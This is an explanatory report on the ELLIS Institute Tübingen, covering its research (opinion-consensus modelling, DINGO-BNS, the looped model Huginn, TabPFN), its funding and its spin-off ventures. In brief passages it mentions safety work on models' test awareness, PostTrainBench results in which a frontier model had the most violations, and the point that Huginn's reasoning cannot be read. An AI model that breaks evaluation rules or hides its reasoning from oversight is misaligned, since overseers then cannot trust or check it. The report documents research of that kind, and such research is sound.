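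They started from a standard model of how people influence each other, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1, and repeatedly updates it by mixing the average opinion of their contacts with their own starting opinion:

new opinion = (1 − α) × starting opinion + α × average of contacts' opinions

The number α measures how easily a person's contacts influence them. If people give some weight to their own starting opinions, and those opinions differ, the group never fully agrees.

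Wu and colleagues added a platform, which shifts people's starting opinions before they talk to each other:

starting opinion = (1 − β) × innate opinion + β × platform's prediction

Here β measures how easily the platform influences someone. After people talk, the platform observes their new opinions and uses them for its next predictions. In the basic version, it predicts that each person will hold the same opinion they held at the end of the last round. The cycle repeats until the predictions stop changing.

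For example, two people have innate opinions of 0 and 1, and α is 0.5 for both. Without a platform, they talk until their opinions settle at 0.33 and 0.67. A platform using those opinions as data then predicts 0.33 and 0.67. If β is 0.5, the next round starts from 0.17 and 0.83 rather than 0 and 1, and ends at 0.39 and 0.61. After more rounds, the opinions settle at 0.40 and 0.60, or at about 0.48 and 0.52 if β is 0.9.

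The platform only repeats what people said in the previous round, without adding an opinion of its own. People had already moved towards each other by then, so each round starts with less disagreement. Wu and colleagues proved that, in networks where everyone has the same number of contacts and the same α and β, the variance of opinions falls as β rises, while the average stays the same. As β approaches 1, everyone ends up with the same opinion, even if people differ in their number of contacts and α.

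They also considered a platform that can observe only some people and predicts that everyone else will hold the average opinion of those it observes. Strangers can still influence someone who ignores all their contacts, because the strangers' opinions affect the prediction that this person sees. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a short account by Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, compares this to online shopping. If someone looks at five products and buys a laptop, the shop may recommend that laptop to a stranger who looks at the same five.

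Wu and colleagues also found that if the platform deliberately keeps showing one person predictions that push them in a chosen direction, the effect on other people grows with those people's trust in the platform, even for someone who ignores the platform entirely. A short experiment that changes people's feeds would miss most of this effect because it builds up over time. They therefore suspect that standard methods underestimate platforms' power.

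They tested the model in simulations based on two real social networks. One had 1,789 Yelp users who were connected as friends and had reviewed the same oyster restaurant, and their star ratings served as opinions. The other had 2,163 members of the social network Pokec and used their attitudes to smoking. With β set to 1, opinions almost converged under all four prediction methods, including some that had to estimate a fifth of the opinions.

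The simulations use real networks and real starting opinions, but the model determines how people change their minds, so the simulations can't show that platforms have this effect in practice. The model also assumes that people always move towards the prediction and never change their contacts. Full agreement requires β to reach 1, which unrealistically means that people's innate opinions have no influence. A platform that gains from showing people more extreme content than they asked for might well have the opposite effect.

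The study shows that accurate predictions can reduce disagreement without anyone intending it, and that models which leave out either the platform or the social network will miss this effect. Abebe and Mendler-Dünner go further than the evidence in their short account, where they call the loop a primary driver of unexplained homogenisation in networks.

### Policy work and outside grants

Andriushchenko and Bernhard Schölkopf contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned and Yoshua Bengio led. More than 100 experts wrote it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings, without recommending policies. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) list Andriushchenko as a chapter lead. According to ELLIS Institute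 Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), he was one of three chapter leads and oversaw the sections on current and future capabilities, while Schölkopf was a senior adviser, as in 2025. This was an influential role for a group that had existed for five months when the report came out, though Andriushchenko surely owed it to his earlier work.

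The safety groups have also raised money from outside:

- **Coefficient Giving**, an American philanthropic funder, gave Andriushchenko 1 million dollars for his safety research, as ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* reports. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it had already supported his doctorate with a fellowship.
- **The UK government** is funding the work on test awareness for two years, which pays for five full-time researchers. The money comes through the Alignment Project, a programme that chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.
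- **Schmidt Sciences**, another American philanthropic organisation, supports Andriushchenko through its programme on trustworthy AI. Schmidt Sciences' *Maksym Andriushchenko* gives no amount.

The size of the British grant is not public either, but the AI Security Institute said that its 2025 grants ranged from 50,000 to 1 million pounds. Five researchers for two years would cost very roughly 800,000 euros on German public-sector pay, so this grant is probably in the upper half of that range. With the money from Coefficient Giving, the total is roughly 1.7 million euros. At the rough estimate of 0.67 to 0.83 million euros per group per year, the three safety groups would receive 4 to 5 million euros from the Hector foundation and the state over two years. The outside grants add substantially to that funding but could not replace it.

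The outside grants also depend to some extent on the Hector Foundation's money. A two-year grant can pay for doctoral students and postdocs, but the group leader first needs a six-year post, which the foundation funds. The outside money is also concentrated on AI safety and largely on Andriushchenko, who has a part in all three grants. AI safety currently attracts wealthy donors, while research on the social effects of algorithms probably attracts fewer. In their opinion study, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner thank the Hector Foundation. The other funding they acknowledge is an Andrew Carnegie fellowship for Abebe and support for their doctoral student from the Center for Learning Systems.

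Some of the outside money comes with a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help to fund the Alignment Project, and the Tübingen groups study models from the first two. Andriushchenko has also helped OpenAI and Anthropic test their models, and according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, he co-founded Exponential Security Labs in June 2026. There is no sign so far that these ties have softened the research. In *PostTrainBench*, which came out the month after the institute announced the British grant, Anthropic's best model at the time had the most violations. The Hector money does not raise the same concern, because the donor does not sell the systems that the groups test.

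## What the other groups have produced and the ventures they started

Three of the most prominent papers with the institute's name on them, on gravitational waves, language models and tabular data, came out between January and March 2025. Researchers at other institutions did much of the work on all three.

### DINGO-BNS

Neutron stars are the very dense remains of exploded stars. When two merge, they send out gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that detectors in the US, Italy and Japan can pick up. They also give off light, which soon fades, so astronomers need to know quickly where to point their telescopes. In 2017, telescopes found the light from one merger 11 hours after its gravitational waves arrived. By July 2026 the detectors had confirmed 390 mergers of black holes and neutron stars, but the 2017 merger was still the only one astronomers had also seen with telescopes,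 according to Yallup, Prathaban and colleagues (2026), in *Ab Initio Real-Time Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation*.

Conventional software tries millions of possible mergers and compares the signal each would produce with the data, which can take hours or days. Dax, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*, did most of the computing in advance. They simulated 30 million signals with detector noise and trained a neural network on them, which took five to seven days on one graphics processor. The network, DINGO-BNS, turns a recording into a probability distribution over 17 properties of the merger, such as the masses of the stars, their distance and their position in the sky. It was trained to give a high probability to the true properties of each simulated merger.

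The length of the signals was a problem. An earlier version for black holes became unreliable beyond about 16 seconds, and a neutron-star signal lasts for minutes. Its pitch rises as the stars approach each other, at a rate that depends mainly on one combination of their masses, m₁ and m₂:

chirp mass = (m₁ × m₂)^(3/5) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

If the chirp mass is roughly known, the expected rise in pitch can be removed and the rest stored at lower resolution, which shrinks the data about a hundredfold. The chirp mass of a new event is unknown, so Dax and colleagues trained the network on many narrow ranges of chirp mass and gave it the range as an input each time. When a signal arrives, the program can try 241 overlapping ranges at once and keep the one that fits best.

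A network can be wrong without any visible sign, so DINGO-BNS checks its answers against the physics. It draws, say, 50,000 possible mergers from the network's distribution and gives each one a weight:

weight = (fit to the data × prior plausibility) ÷ probability according to the network

If the network were perfect, all the weights would be equal. Where it is slightly off, the weights correct the error, but the effective number of samples falls. For the 2017 merger, with the sky position supplied, the effective share was 10.8 percent, or about 5,400 of 50,000 samples. A very low share means astronomers should not trust the result. Drawing and checking the samples takes less than 0.6 seconds.

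Detectors pick up the signal minutes before the stars collide, and DINGO-BNS can estimate their position from the part that has already arrived, so telescopes could be in place for the collision. The standard quick program, BAYESTAR, also takes only seconds but uses approximations, and DINGO-BNS typically gives a search area 30 percent smaller. The best precise method that Dax and colleagues cite needed six minutes for the position and two hours for everything else.

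The one-second figure excludes the time needed beforehand to estimate the detector noise, remove glitches and transfer the data. The 2017 signal overlapped with a loud glitch, and the test used data that others had already cleaned. In one test, a network trained to adapt to changing noise had an average effective share of only 22 percent, compared with 71 percent for networks trained for a fixed noise level.

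Nothing has clearly replaced DINGO-BNS, which Yallup and colleagues call arguably the state of the art for real-time analysis. Their method takes a median of 89 seconds, but it needs no training, so astronomers can change the detectors or the physical model without taking days to train a new network. The DINGO team has also addressed the need for retraining in its work on black holes. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) used a single network for a set of analyses that would previously have required 94 networks.

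The institute played a modest part in DINGO-BNS. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green et al., 2024), the July 2024 preprint, has ten authors, and only two of them, Jonas Wildberger and Bernhard Schölkopf, gave the institute as their address. Maximilian Dax was at MPI-IS, and the computing ran on Max Planck machines. By the time the paper appeared in Nature, Dax was a postdoc at ETH Zurich and the institute, according to the press release on idw.

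### A language model that thinks in loops

A language model normally runs a fixed stack of layers once for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Reasoning models spend more computation on hard problems by writing out intermediate steps. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe a model they built that can compute for longer without writing out these steps, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They named it Huginn, after a raven in Norse mythology whose name means "thought".

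Huginn has two opening layers, which turn the text into an internal representation, and two closing layers, which predict the next token. Between them is a block of four layers that runs repeatedly. It starts from random numbers and updates them in each loop:

new state = block(text representation, old state)

Each loop receives the text again, so that the question is not lost. Only four of the eight layers repeat, so with 32 loops the model does the work of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging about 32, so that users could choose the number later.

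They trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens, using up to 4,096 processors of the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. Their first two attempts failed. In one, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore the loop, so 32 rounds were no better than one. They solved this by rearranging the layers and using a much lower learning rate.

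More loops helped, especially on harder questions:

| Loops | Easy science questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% |

Guessing would give 25 percent. On school maths problems, the model went from zero with one loop to 34.8 percent with 32.

To find out whether the loops were responsible, Geiping and colleagues trained a second model that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8 percent of the maths problems, while the looped model solved 9.0 percent. The looped model also used far more computation on each token, so the comparison shows that loops improve the performance of a model of a given size, but not that they are the best use of a given amount of computing. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with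 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training text as Huginn, solved 61.9 percent of the problems.

The design also has practical drawbacks. Each loop adds delay, and standard software stores data for every loop, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. Geiping and colleagues had partly addressed the storage problem by showing that Huginn did no worse in a chat test when it kept data for only four loops. A more awkward drawback for Geiping, whose group also studies safety, is that people can't read the model's reasoning if the model doesn't write it down.

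Newer models outperform Huginn. *ARLoop* (November 2026) describes a looped model that performs substantially better with fewer parameters, less data and fewer loops. Huginn is still an important starting point for later work. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) sorts most looped language models into two families and names one after Huginn, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes many later variations on Huginn's idea. The team published its training data and code, which probably helped.

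Jonas Geiping was the only one of the nine authors at the institute. Six were at the University of Maryland, his previous employer, and two at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. But he was the first author and had worked in Tübingen for more than a year by the time of the main training run, so the institute deserves more credit for Huginn than for DINGO-BNS.

### TabPFN

Much of the world's data is in tables. A hospital might have one row per patient, with columns for age, blood pressure and whether the patient later fell ill, and want to predict whether new patients will fall ill. For about twenty years, the best methods for this were based on decision trees, which have to be trained from scratch on each table.

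In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network, TabPFN, to handle any small table, using around 100 million artificial tables instead of real ones. To make each table, their program generates a random network of causes and effects, feeds random numbers through it, and picks some points in the network as columns and one as the answer. It then hides the answer in some rows, and TabPFN has to fill it in. Once trained, TabPFN reads a real table in one go, much as a chatbot reads examples in a prompt, and predicts the missing answers without further training.

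TabPFN was tested on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On a scale where the best method for each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 at sorting cases into categories. CatBoost, its strongest rival, averaged 0.822 after four hours of tuning. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds, which is the basis for the advertised 5,140-fold speed-up.

That figure compares an untuned method with heavily tuned ones. TabPFN is slower at making single predictions. With a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it takes 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, while CatBoost takes 0.0002 seconds. Hollmann and colleagues also recommended the older methods for larger tables.

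Prior Labs, which Frank Hutter co-founded, released a successor, TabPFN-2.5, in November 2025 for tables of up to 50,000 rows. But the advantage over older methods does not seem to hold everywhere. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no clear lead for such models in medicine, one of the main uses Hollmann and colleagues had in mind.

The institute contributed least to this paper. The eight authors worked mainly at the University of Freiburg, with others at the Charité hospital in Berlin and Prior Labs. The institute is listed last among six addresses, presumably as the second or third affiliation of Hutter, who had only just joined it.

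### Six other groups

Three groups try to make models train better or run more efficiently. Antonio Orvieto studies how a model's design interacts with its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. For *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models to find out why the most popular optimiser, Adam, works so well. They found that two of its settings can be set to the same value with almost no loss in performance, which leaves developers one fewer setting to tune.

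Konstantin Rusch works on small models, including state space models, which compress their input into a memory of fixed size. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Nazari and colleagues, including Rusch, 2025) showed how to detect and remove the less useful parts of that memory during training, which makes the rest of the training faster. Shiwei Liu specialises in the efficiency of large models. He co-wrote *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025), which found that the deeper layers of many language models contribute surprisingly little and proposed a simple rescaling to fix this. The paper was first published some months before he came to Tübingen.

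Wieland Brendel's group wants machines to see and understand the world as people do. In September 2026, he and Jana Zeller presented a benchmark under the title "Seeing Isn't Reasoning". The institute describes it as a challenge for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The benchmark is probably MentisOculi, which tests the limits of reasoning with mental images and which their team presented at ICML that summer.

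Jakob Macke develops methods that help scientists interpret complicated data, especially in neuroscience. Before he joined the institute, he also worked on the black-hole study by Kofler and colleagues. For each of seven signals, they estimated the mass and spin of the final black hole separately from the early and late parts. The two estimates should match if Einstein's theory of gravity is right, and overall they did.

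Kashyap Chitta's Physical AI Lab, the newest of the six groups, studies how robots and self-driving cars can learn in simulation as well as on the road. The results the institute cites, top awards in several autonomous-driving competitions, are from his earlier work.

### Why paper counts say little

In November 2026, ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced that it had 48 papers at that year's NeurIPS, two of them selected for talks, and that its researchers were helping to organise three workshops. That was 71 percent more papers than the 28 it had two years earlier (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *From Tübingen to Vancouver*, 2024), while the number of PIs at least doubled over the same period.

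But the institute's neighbours count many of the same papers. The University of Tübingen's machine-learning cluster lists both *PostTrainBench* and MentisOculi in *ICML Papers 2026* (2026). The cluster also counted 39 NeurIPS papers of its own in 2025 and claimed a part in DINGO-BNS through Dax, Schölkopf and Macke (University of Tübingen, *Neural network deciphers gravitational waves from merging neutron stars in a second*, 2025). Adding up the figures for Tübingen would therefore count some papers two or three times.

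Researchers with several affiliations should list them all, so the institute's total can include papers that would have been written without it. Schölkopf's group, Empirical Inference, is an extreme case because it is a long-established Max Planck department that the institute also includes among its own research groups. A count of papers whose first authors the institute pays would be more useful, but the institute has not published one.

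### The ventures

Researchers connected with the institute have started at least four ventures, three of them within about two months in 2026:

| Venture | Announced | PI among the founders | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polybot | February 2025 | None named | SPRIND, about €220,000 |
| KE:SAI | May 2026 | Chitta | Kyutai, amount not public |
| Exponential Security Labs | June 2026 | Andriushchenko | None named |
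| Ontic Labs | July 2026 | Brendel | SPRIND, up to €3 million |

**KE:SAI** (Kyutai ELLIS Scalable Autonomous Intelligence) is a non-profit laboratory with offices in Tübingen and Paris. It is a partnership between the institute and Kyutai, a French AI lab that started with money from the telecoms group iliad, the shipping company CMA CGM and the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Andreas Geiger, a professor at the university, is chief executive, Chitta is chief technology officer, and Schölkopf is also a co-founder. Its first goal is a complete self-driving system that anyone can use and modify. According to the launch statement published by the Tübingen AI Center, Kyutai provides the initial funding. The institute contributes its name and some of its people, but apparently no cash.

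**Ontic Labs** is a company that Brendel founded with four researchers from Tübingen to build "world models", which learn from video how objects move and behave, so that robots can cope with unfamiliar situations. SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, funds it without taking shares. Ontic is one of ten teams in a European programme worth 125 million euros, and at most three will be left after two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026). People from the institute are also behind KE:SAI, another lab working on world models for robots.

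**Exponential Security Labs** plans to protect AI agents with other agents, some of which attack a system to find its weaknesses while others block harmful actions. Maksym Andriushchenko founded it with Naman Deep Singh, Anselm Paulus and Matthias Hein, a professor at the university. The institute's role seems limited to employing Andriushchenko and publicising the company.

**Polybot** builds robots that pick tomatoes in greenhouses. The institute did more for Polybot than for the other companies. It supported the project with MPI-IS and the Tübingen AI Center before SPRIND paid for seven months of start-up preparation, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *From research to startup* (2025). SPRIND's *PIONEER VINE TOMATO* mentions plans for private investment, a full pilot in summer 2026 and the first deliveries in early 2027. Polybot says that its robots already work for customers. A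 German competitor, Eternal Ag, raised 8 million euros for its own tomato-picking robots, according to Leonida's *Eternal Ag Lands EUR 8M for Autonomous Harvesting Robots* (2026).

### Do the ventures help the institute?

The best argument for the ventures is that they give people a reason to stay in Tübingen. A local company or laboratory might keep a researcher in town after the six-year contract ends, and it can hire doctoral graduates who would otherwise go to California. KE:SAI may already have helped in this way, since the institute announced Chitta's move from NVIDIA only after the lab's launch.

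Ventures also bring in more money than the institute can provide. Three million euros is very roughly what a research group would get from the Hector Foundation and the state over four years.

Founding a company takes a lot of time. Four of the remaining 12 PIs, including Hutter with Prior Labs, have a venture on the side, and Schölkopf has added KE:SAI to his several other posts. Andriushchenko's research group was only nine months old when he co-founded his company. It would be bad for the institute if PIs spent the time they save by not teaching on investors and customers. ELLIS Institute Tübingen describes Chitta as "balancing these parallel roles" but doesn't say how many days a week he spends on each.

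KE:SAI is the easiest to defend, because it is non-profit, publishes its work and studies the same questions as Chitta's group. Ontic Labs is harder to defend, because staying in the SPRIND programme means outdoing at least seven other teams in two years, which is difficult to do part-time. If it succeeds, Brendel may well stay in Tübingen, but he might no longer have time to be a PI.
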